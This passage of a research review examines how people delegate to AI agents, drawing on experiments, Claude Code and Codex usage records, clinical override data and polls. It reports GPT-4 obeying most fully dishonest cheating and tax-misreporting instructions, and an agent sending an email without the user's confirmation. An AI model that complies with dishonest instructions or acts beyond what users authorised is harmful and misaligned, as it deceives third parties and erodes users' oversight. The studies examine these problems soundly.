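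The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one was fully honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Some may also have chosen a middle setting without thinking of it as a lie. But the pattern held when the researchers changed the dial's labels and when they analysed the numbers reported instead of counting honest people.

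In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the instructions were vague, but about half did so regardless of the type of instruction. The opportunity to cheat discreetly therefore changed what people asked the machine to do without affecting how many used it.

When people could write instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions in the die-roll task asked for some cheating, whether they were for another person or for the language model GPT-4. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the fully dishonest instructions, while people, who could earn a bonus for complying, obeyed 42%. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% for GPT-4 and 26% for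 people.

GPT-4 and the other models in these experiments are old, so their cheating rates may not apply to current systems. The models cheated less when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to each instruction, while general reminders about honesty were less effective. In both the die-roll and tax experiments, 74% of the people who had given instructions said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had asked for cheating.

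In another of the experiments, participants could choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They tended to prefer agents that had lied, because the lies would earn participants money. They were also more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had participants report the result of a random draw. Either a person or a machine might check the report and fine them for lying. When participants knew how the checks worked, they exaggerated about as much to the machine as to the person. When they didn't know, they exaggerated more to the machine, and tended either to tell the truth or to claim the maximum. A firm that uses software to audit its employees might get more honest reports if it explained how the audit works.

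### When the algorithm discriminates

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues compared reactions to the same discrimination by a person and by an algorithm. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because women's applications received lower ratings. Some read that a human resources specialist rated the applications, and others that an algorithm did.

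In the main test, with 770 people, average outrage was 73 out of 100 when the screener was human and 61 when it was an algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The researchers first tested 240 people, found no significant difference and then added more participants, which makes a false positive more likely. But the same pattern appeared in five further experiments on discrimination based on race, age or gender. The smallest effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation, was in a sample of about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population.

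People were more outraged when the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. A user who learns that an agent is biased may similarly want to know whether its makers were careless or intended the bias.

Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when its algorithm had discriminated than when an employee had. A company that delegates decisions about applicants to software could therefore face less blame for discrimination, even if the software treats applicants no better than employees would. It would also receive less credit if the software reduced discrimination.

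People can feel less outrage at an algorithm without trusting it more. In the study by Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, harmful behaviour by an AI spread distrust more than harmful behaviour by a person did. These results are compatible because outrage depends on whether people think someone meant to do harm, while distrust depends on whether they expect the harm to happen again. A manager might feel no anger at a screening algorithm and still stop using it, because it would apply the same bias to every applicant.

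A biased algorithm can be as accurate as an unbiased one. Suppose two screening tools assess the same 500 men and 500 women, and each makes 100 mistakes, all of them rejections of suitable applicants. One tool wrongly rejects 50 women and 50 men, and the other wrongly rejects 90 women and 10 men. Both are right 90% of the time, so an employer who looked only at accuracy would see no difference between them.

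*Is It Fair to be Accurate?* (Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants read about a company that hired or dismissed employees using either an accurate algorithm biased by gender or a fair but less accurate one. Participants disapproved more of the biased algorithm, which made them more inclined to criticise the company to others. They praised the company more for using the fair algorithm, but their approval depended on how much accuracy the company gave up. The researchers mention earlier work in which people put efficiency ahead of fairness, so the preference for fairness may not hold everywhere.

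These experiments measured what bystanders thought of a company, not whether they would use its algorithm themselves. A hiring manager might react differently because an inaccurate tool makes her miss out on good employees, while a biased one mostly harms applicants she never meets. She might therefore stop using an inaccurate tool sooner than a biased one, even if she would criticise another company for using the biased one. Researchers could test this by asking managers whether they would use a tool to fill their own vacancies, after telling them either that it was inaccurate or that it was biased, with the same number of suitable applicants wrongly rejected in both cases.

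## Usage records of AI agents and other deployed systems

Companies that run AI agents can see people delegate real work for months, while most experiments last less than an hour. The companies' records show how much freedom users gave an agent, but rarely how often the agent was right. Without both measures, nobody can tell whether people give an agent more freedom because it has performed well.

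Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the most detailed published usage records, which are for Claude Code. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, and the company benefits when people use it more, so the paper's interpretations deserve more caution than its counts.

### What experienced users do differently

| Measure | From | To | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran without manual approval | about 20% | over 40% | Users with fewer than 50 sessions, and with 750 |
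| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% | Users with about 10 sessions, and more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes | October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The "longest turns" are at the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so most delegation was still brief, and the growth came from a small number of very long runs. These had become somewhat shorter again by mid-February. Anthropic suggests this was because its user base had doubled since January and people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

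Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic thinks they have shifted to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions might rise even if people objected no more often than before, because users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop a command they could otherwise have refused at the prompt.

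Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The length of a turn also depends on the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A short turn may therefore reflect the agent's caution rather than the user's.

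Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. The difference would probably be reversed if people supervised agents most closely where mistakes were most likely. Anthropic's explanation for the lower figure is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. These figures are Claude's estimates too, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

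### Did the agent earn its freedom?

The figures for Anthropic's staff fit the idea of earned trust best. Their interventions fell while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the intervention count appears to cover tasks of every difficulty. Staff may also have watched the agent as closely as before and found less to correct.

Among users in general, the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that experienced users were probably also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. However, if Claude Code users learn as slowly as participants in the three-task experiment did, even a sudden improvement in the model would lengthen their turns only gradually.

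Habit could produce the same records as trust. A programmer who has approved a thousand harmless commands may turn off the approval prompts because she has learned that the agent is reliable, or because she is tired of clicking. The original settings also required approval for every action, so new users could only give the agent more autonomy, not less. Someone who wanted to turn the prompts off on her first day, but took a month to find the setting, would appear in the records as someone whose trust had grown.

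Harder tasks might explain both trends. A longer job involves more commands, so approving each one becomes more tedious, and it probably needs more corrections.

Finally, cautious users may have left. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, of whom 20 always let it run without approval and 80 never do. If the whole first group and only 30 of the second are still using it 750 sessions later, the share of sessions without approval will have doubled from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The users in Anthropic's comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so those with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have been unusual from the start. Anthropic could check this by looking at how the same people behaved in their first 50 sessions, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

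Earned trust probably explains part of the increase, because people who had merely stopped paying attention would interrupt the agent less, not more. But the study doesn't report how often the agent succeeded for each user, so it can't show that people gave more freedom to agents that had worked well for them.

Anthropic goes further and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It relies partly on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this estimate can't be compared directly with the length of a turn, because it measures human working time rather than how long the agent runs. A more serious problem is that the estimate is for a success rate of 50%, far below the 97.5% at which the programmer could stop checking jobs where a mistake costs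 $100. An agent that fails half its five-hour tasks shouldn't do them unsupervised, so users who kept it on shorter jobs may have been right.

### Approving almost everything

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts. This could be because the agent rarely proposes anything objectionable or because users rarely check what they are approving.

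An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a user catches dangerous requests. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 20 of the requests are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 20, along with 50 harmless requests that she doesn't need. A careless user refuses only 3 of the dangerous requests and 67 harmless ones. Both approve 93% of the requests. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its study of paid testers.

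Users approved 97% of prompts in the more recent period and refused 3%, down from 7%. The agent may have improved, or users may be reading the prompts less. The prompts may also have changed between the two periods.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests from AI agents. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because few people like to admit carelessness. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

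In the survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent was working in an isolated environment, and 81.3% when its access was clearly limited. Fewer (57.0%) said this about trusting the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. If these answers are accurate, limits on the possible damage matter to more people than the agent's record does. That is reasonable, because under the delegation rule, halving the harm from a mistake does as much to justify leaving an agent alone as halving its error rate.

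Many users no longer decide case by case whether to allow an agent's actions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

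Standing permissions like these do not change with the agent's performance. If a programmer clicks "don't ask again" in March and an update in June makes the agent worse at her kind of work, the agent keeps its permission until she remembers to revoke it. Until then, her settings reflect how much she trusted it in March. Data from after August 2026, when auto mode became the default on several plans, will be even harder to interpret.

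### Larger jobs for the same model

OpenAI has published similar records for its agent, Codex. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. By May it was 25.6%, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). These figures are rough because a language model estimated how long the tasks would take a person. They also don't show whether Codex succeeded or whether anyone checked the results.

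The most useful evidence in the Codex study compares groups of users. In one week in June 2026, only 10.7% of OpenAI's staff who used Codex never ran more than one agent at a time, compared with 63.9% of individual customers and 67.4% of people using it through an organisation. Johnston and colleagues reason that if adoption depended only on what the model could do, it would be similar wherever the same model was available. They point to differences in access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the agent's work. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits.

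This is fairly good evidence that how much people delegate depends on more than the model's accuracy. It isn't conclusive, because Codex may make fewer mistakes when the people instructing it work at the company that built it.

The heaviest users can't be watching their agents closely. OpenAI staff at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, which would mean about nine agents running at once if it all took place in an eight-hour working day. They could still review the finished work, but the records don't show how carefully they did.

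Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and examines success as well as autonomy. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent took about 5 actions per instruction from users rated as novices and about 12 per instruction from experts. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

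The agent therefore worked better for the people who set off longer runs, as one would expect if people gave it more autonomy when it was more accurate. But the agent may do more when it receives clearer instructions, whether or not the user trusts it. Much of the gap in run length between experts and novices also reflects other differences between their sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the model and similar factors, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up its five-point scale of expertise. By that estimate, experts' runs were about 40% longer than novices', compared with more than twice as long in the raw figures.

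The ratings of expertise and success are also not independent, because Claude judged both from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A user might have looked more expert just because the session went smoothly.

Outsiders can rarely check such classifications. In a 2026 pilot project, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of its usage data. One group, from Stanford University, found that more than half of Claude conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The researchers had expected people to delegate less of this work. But Claude had classified the conversations, and for privacy reasons nobody could read them to check the results.

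### Code that developers kept

Researchers can study agents without relying on the companies that make them when developers volunteer their records. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their exchanges with coding agents. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Because the records were linked to each project's history, the researchers could see which lines the agent wrote and which of those the programmer kept.

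The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the kept code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months of the data. This is a large increase in autonomy, though early adopters who volunteer to publish their work may not be typical users.

For each line kept, the code from those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses as code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code that people and agents wrote together. An automated scanner counted the weaknesses, and some may be harmless. Developers may also let agents write everything mainly in projects where security matters little. But if these projects were at all like the others, developers gave agents the most freedom in the sessions that produced the least secure code.

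People kept 65.0% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the code could have been better or people could have checked it less. The security results make the second explanation seem more likely.

Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they waited until it had stopped and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A measure of supervision that counted only interruptions would therefore miss about nine in ten of users' objections. Even so, a language model rated 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so objecting to an agent's work seems to be a normal part of using one.

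### Two small experiments with agents that act

Usage records don't show what people were thinking, but researchers can ask people straight after a task. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

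| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking them to confirm it. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for a user's regret that an agent acted beyond what she would have authorised, even if it did the job well. One student had told the agent to send the email but still said that it should have waited for a review.

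The students accepted more autonomy when the agent checked which assignment to submit, although a mistake there could have lowered their grade. The agent only identified the file, so they could check it before submitting. An email is different because nobody can take it back and another person reads it. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Accuracy may have mattered more than they suggest. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the fall in trust could have been a response to a worse result. A better test would have the agent write equally good emails for everyone but ask only half of the students for confirmation. Most participants wanted better previews of what the agent was about to do, but previews may not improve their judgment, since people in the plan-reading experiment trusted flawed plans as often as good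 ones.

Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, looked at what people do when they can either delegate a task or do it themselves. They asked 73 students to complete 16 tasks on a website, such as editing a profile or deleting a user. Twenty-three students had only the ordinary menus and forms, 25 also had an AI assistant that could do the tasks for them, and 25 had the assistant and were told to use it as much as possible.

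The students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, about the same as for looking something up and more than the 0.25 for updating a record. If they had delegated according to risk, they would have used it least for deletions. The differences between types of task were not statistically significant, but about half the variation in use was between individual students. Some used the assistant for many tasks and others hardly at all, even when told to rely on it.

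All the students had the same assistant, so differences in its design or general ability can't explain why some used it so much more than others. Similarly, John Lee found that operators of the simulated plant had personal preferences for automatic or manual control. But Dizon and colleagues didn't measure the students' trust in machines, so they can't say how the heavy users differed from the rest. They also counted messages, not delegated tasks, and someone may use an assistant as often for risky work as for other work but word the risky requests more carefully.

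In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. The students did not show this reluctance, perhaps because they were less cautious than working programmers or did not care what happened to records on a website built for an experiment.

### Overrides in clinics, courts and child protection

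Outside software, some researchers have recorded both how often people overrode a system and whether they were right to. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied warnings that appear when a clinician prescribes a drug. The system gave 157,483 warnings on about two million orders, and clinicians overrode 52.6% of the warnings. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

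The results for two kinds of warning show that override rates alone reveal little about whether clinicians were right to override. Clinicians overrode warnings about allergies and warnings about patients with poor kidney function at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides. Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about 6% of all allergy warnings and 69% of all kidney warnings.

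Clinicians may have received so many unhelpful warnings that they learned to ignore the useful ones too, as people in the gauge experiment did when their alarm was often false. The figures don't prove this, because clinicians could have had other reasons to reject advice about kidneys, such as disagreeing with the recommended dose.

In court, it is harder to tell whether an override was right. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may later learn that the defendant committed another crime, but nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used differences between judges to estimate these missing outcomes. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than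 the algorithm, so banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the few who knew when to disagree.

People can sometimes tell when a system is wrong without being told. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 for risk, and call screeners use the score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some incorrect scores, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later compared with the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Screeners had been less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could judge the score against what they had heard from the caller and the family's history, which they could look up.

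A company could use a similar fault to test whether users' trust in an agent changes with its accuracy. An update will eventually make a coding agent worse at some kinds of work and leave others unchanged. The company could then check whether users who do the affected kinds of work started approving fewer commands automatically, and after how many mistakes.

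## Surveys of what people say they would delegate

Usage records cover only people who already use an agent. Surveys also reach people who have never tried one or have decided against it, and researchers can ask about tasks that few people delegate yet. But respondents don't have to act on their answers, so someone can say she would let an agent book her holiday without having to take the holiday it books.

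### Which tasks people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults the same questions about tasks from nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area, drawn at random from five. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

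| Area | Example of a task | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Making flashcards | 2.26 |
| Household | Adjusting heating and lighting | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Tracking medication | 1.95 |
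| Creative work | Drafting a story | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

People wanted the AI to do everything in 15% of cases and nothing in 16%. For mental health, 32% of answers were "none". Opinion was most divided on personal finance, where 17% of answers were "the entire amount" and 19% were "none". Only about 58 people considered each task, which is too few to compare tasks within an area.

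Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both to do each task. Trust averaged 3.02 for the AI agent and was about the same for the human (3.41) and the team (3.43). Participants may have trusted the team too much, since the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

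Wheeler and colleagues gave people a list of possible reasons for their choices but don't report which ones people chose, so the best evidence about reasons is how their other answers related to wanting more automation. Trust in the agent was most strongly related. People who trusted it one point more wanted about half a point more automation. People also wanted more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling. Privacy worries made no detectable difference once the analysis accounted for the other answers.

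The link with trust is partly built into the questions, because trusting an agent "to complete this task for you" is close to wanting it to do the task. Even so, by this estimate, trust would account for less than half of the difference in how much automation people wanted for travel and for mental health, since they trusted an AI agent only 0.83 points more with travel. The main question also told people to suppose that the AI could do the task, so some of their reluctance probably had nothing to do with reliability. For example, having an AI write a journal entry could defeat the purpose of keeping a journal, even if the entry were excellent.

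Wheeler and colleagues conclude that many people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". In written answers from people who wanted at least some automation, 66% asked for help or guidance, 48% asked the AI to do the task itself, and 26% asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. Others may have assumed the AI would ask them, but the answers show a wish for help much more clearly than a wish for control.

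These participants were also unusually keen on AI. About 62% had a positive attitude to it, and 54% used language models at least once a day. The general public is probably less willing to delegate.

### Public polls

National polls find more reluctance. In October 2026, the market research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australian adults which of ten tasks they would let an agent do without checking first (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). Half chose none. A quarter would let it add items to a shopping list, 19% would let it negotiate a lower bill, and 17% would let it manage their calendar. Only 8% would let it book flights or holidays, and 7% would let it make a purchase.

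These answers seem to depend on what people could lose. If an agent fails to negotiate a lower bill, the bill usually stays the same, but booking a flight for the wrong day could be expensive.

In the American survey, travel was the area people most wanted to automate. This doesn't contradict the Australian result, because the American survey's travel tasks included writing packing lists and finding restaurants, and someone who wanted the AI to do "the entire amount" might still have expected it to ask before paying. When Conjointly asked 1,385 Americans its own questions, 40% said they would let an agent do none of the ten tasks unchecked, so there is also some difference between the countries. Age made a larger difference. Among Australians under 30, 38% would consider using a personal agent, compared with 12% of those over 55.

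British polls show that answers depend heavily on the question. YouGov asked Britons which tasks they would never trust AI with, and 72% chose acting on their behalf without approval for each action, while only 42% chose making travel decisions. So at least 30% of respondents ruled out unapproved action in general but not AI making travel decisions. Some may have assumed they would approve the travel decisions, but others may find it easier to reject an abstract idea than a particular use.

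Research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that 16% of consumers used AI to help with their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain or compare information rather than to delegate decisions. Consumers were less willing to use AI as its autonomy increased.

In autumn 2024, the research organisation NatCen found that 31% of British adults preferred humans to make and explain decisions. NatCen presents this as a preference that outweighed accuracy. If so, a better record of accuracy might not persuade these people to delegate. NatCen used a better sample than most pollsters, a panel recruited through random surveys whose members could answer online or by telephone. But the survey is now two years old, and few respondents would have used an agent that acts by itself.

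### More trusted than a best friend

The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries for *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026). It reported that 74% would trust an AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them.

This statement compares trust in an agent with trust in a best friend, so a person can agree with it without being willing to let either of them buy anything. Suppose she thinks an agent would find her the best insurance policy 40% of the time and her best friend would find it 10% of the time. She trusts the agent more for this purchase but might still choose the policy herself. People trust a best friend with secrets and in a crisis, which has little to do with comparing insurance prices.

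The description of the agent may also have affected people's answers. The Accenture report defines an AI agent as software that acts "within set permissions". If respondents had this definition in mind, they were judging an agent that never exceeds its instructions, whereas real agents sometimes do.

Other results from the same survey are much closer to the Australian poll. The consulting firm EY (2026) also asked people in several countries what they had already done, rather than what they would do.

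| Survey | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Would trust an agent more than a best friend to make a purchase | 74% |
| Wright and colleagues | Would let an agent choose a purchase, then approve the payment | 32% |
| EY | Have used an agent to buy something | 10% |
| Wright and colleagues | Would let an agent choose and buy within set limits | 9% |
| Laguilles | Would let an agent make a purchase without approval | 7% |

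The samples differ, but the three lowest figures are close together and the best-friend figure is far from all the others. The best-friend figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people would let an agent spend their money.

The figure became more misleading as others repeated it. Outsourcing Today's *Accenture study* describes it as the share of people who trust an agent more than "a friend's recommendation", and its headline states that 74% of consumers are ready to let an agent shop for them. The headline writer may have confused two results, because 74% is also the share of respondents who would let an agent carry out specific instructions, such as reordering a product or renewing a subscription.

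Accenture advises companies on using AI, so it benefits if they believe that their customers are about to delegate their shopping. With dozens of results to choose from, it had a reason not to open its report with the 9%. That incentive doesn't mean that it invented or distorted any answers.

Commercial sponsors can benefit from surveys that find low trust. TechRadar's *Trust is not keeping pace with technological capability* reports British results from EY in which 74% of people had used AI in the past six months but only 14% felt comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI. In its release on those results, EY (2026) urged organisations to show how they govern autonomous systems, which consultants help them do. Two sellers of automation and computing services paid for a survey of 603 business and technology leaders, in which 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune,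 2025). Sellers can use such a result to argue that companies need better tools.

### Did companies lose confidence in a month?

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that companies became much more cautious between July and August 2026. The technology news site VentureBeat asked technical leaders whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review, or planned to within a year. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share answering yes to either fell from 75% to 56%.

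The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with such agents. The July survey had 108 respondents in all, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary of that month's results by the consultancy Renascence. Even if both samples had been random, the true fall could have been from about 6 to 32 percentage points.

Both samples were made up of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so neither was random. The July and August figures come from different respondents, so they can't show that any organisation changed its policy, although Plumb writes of a "meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations".

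In August, 53% of respondents had the final say on buying AI, up from 44% in July. This doesn't explain the fall, since the share dropped even further among those people, from 88% to 61%. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, because the share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely adopt new tools that quickly.

The question also combines what companies do with what they plan. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June, 34% of 157 organisations already allowed such changes and 33% were working towards allowing them. In August, the corresponding shares of all respondents were 27% and 20%. The drop from 34% to 27% could easily be due to chance, so any real change may have been mostly in plans, which are easy to revise.

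Renascence has already drawn the opposite conclusion from this survey series. Its summary of the July results says that companies that had suffered an agent's failure were moving faster to remove human review. It also cites a rise from 5% to 13% in the share of respondents who trusted automated testing, or from about 8 people in June to 14 in July. Security incidents that summer may have made some companies more careful, but the surveys can't show this unless VentureBeat asks the same companies again.

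### Why people sound warier than they act

Most people say they want to approve every action, yet users of coding agents approve nearly everything and often turn the approval prompts off. Part of this contrast comes from confusing use with delegation. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, 66% said they used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a letter and then reads the letter uses AI without delegating anything. The same distinction explains how 74% of Britons could have used AI while 14% felt comfortable with full autonomy. Surveys about shopping come closer to asking about the same act, and in those the share of people who had used an agent is almost equal to the share who would let one buy for them.

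Polls and usage records also cover different people. Suppose 7% of adults would let an agent buy things without their approval, and only those adults sign up for a shopping agent. A pollster would find that 93% of the public refuse to delegate purchases, while the company's records would show that all its customers delegate them.

The stakes also differ. Polls tend to cover money, health and personal data, while the most detailed usage records are for software. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of her code, but a traveller may be unable to get a refund for a flight.

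Hypothetical questions also leave out the time and effort that checking takes. A Briton who tells a pollster that she wants to approve each action doesn't have to do the approving, while a programmer who wants the same from her agent may have to click every few seconds. Under the delegation rule, if checking took no time or effort, people should check any agent that is ever wrong. The person in the poll and a programmer who turns off the approval prompts could therefore have the same opinion of the agent. It would be better to ask people whether they would spend an extra half hour a day approving an agent's actions.

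People can also be careless when estimating benefits if nothing depends on their answer. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for an AI to do each task once. The median answer was $10, but one answer was $200,000.

Some people use AI because they see little alternative. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults for King's College London, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI. An employee whose company replaces its help desk with a chatbot will use the chatbot whether or not she trusts it. Lack of choice explains routine use better than delegation, because people can usually still require an AI agent to ask for approval before it acts. In the same survey, 42% said they deliberately limited how much AI they used.

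To measure how much each explanation matters, researchers would need to question people and then observe them. They could ask new users of an agent which actions they intend to approve themselves, then compare their answers with the settings they use a month later. A user who had planned to approve every purchase but stopped after a week could then say whether she came to trust the agent or got tired of the prompts.

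### Do the trust questions still work?

Most of these polls asked one or two questions about trust, while laboratory researchers often use longer scales. Both are problematic for general-purpose AI agents, because a user's rating of an agent that is much better at some tasks than others will depend on which task she happens to think of. The best-known scale, the one with twelve statements, dates from 2000, when automation usually meant a system with one job. A plant operator could say whether a pump controller was dependable because it did only that job.

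Some statements may also have changed meaning. Few people would have called a pump controller "deceptive", except perhaps to criticize its display. One user might call a chatbot deceptive because it states falsehoods confidently, another because she thinks it intends to mislead her, and a third because she suspects its maker of taking commissions. All three answers would get the same score, although the beliefs behind them call for different responses.

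In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested this scale and a newer one designed for AI. They had 1,485 people watch a trustworthy or untrustworthy chatbot or self-driving car. The newer scale worked well, but the older one needed changes. The results also suggested that trust and distrust are separate attitudes that a person can have at the same time, but researchers often combine the twelve answers into a single score.

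A single score can hide strong mixed feelings. Five of the twelve statements express distrust, and researchers reverse those answers before averaging. A programmer who finds her agent very reliable but also worries about the harm it could do might answer 6 out of 7 to every statement. Her score would be (7 × 6 + 5 × 2)/12, or about 4.3, close to the 4.0 of someone with no opinion who answered 4 throughout. Yet the programmer might delegate a great deal inside a test environment and nothing outside it, while the other person might keep the default settings.

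McGrath and colleagues found that scores on the older scale rise when people read that an AI has performed well, which makes the scale useful for comparing two versions of one system. The finding doesn't show that a 4 means the same for a medical app, a self-driving car and a plant controller 20 years ago. To compare such scores, researchers would first need to show that people with equal trust in two systems answer the statements in the same way.

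Survey questions borrowed from research on trust between people have a similar weakness. Wheeler and colleagues asked about an AI agent and a human worker in identical words, but the averages may not be directly comparable, because a respondent may be thinking about theft when giving a human accountant 3 out of 5 and about arithmetic when giving an AI agent the same score. The survey also asked separately whether the agent would serve its provider's business goals instead of the user's needs. That question is close to what Mayer and colleagues meant by benevolence, but Wheeler and colleagues left it out of their analysis of what predicted delegation.

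Pollsters could avoid some of these problems by asking for an estimate, such as how many of 100 flight bookings an agent would get right. People would still differ in what they counted as right, but researchers could compare the estimates with the agent's record. The published results include no such estimates, so they can't show whether the 92% of Australians who wouldn't let an agent book a flight unchecked are underestimating agents.

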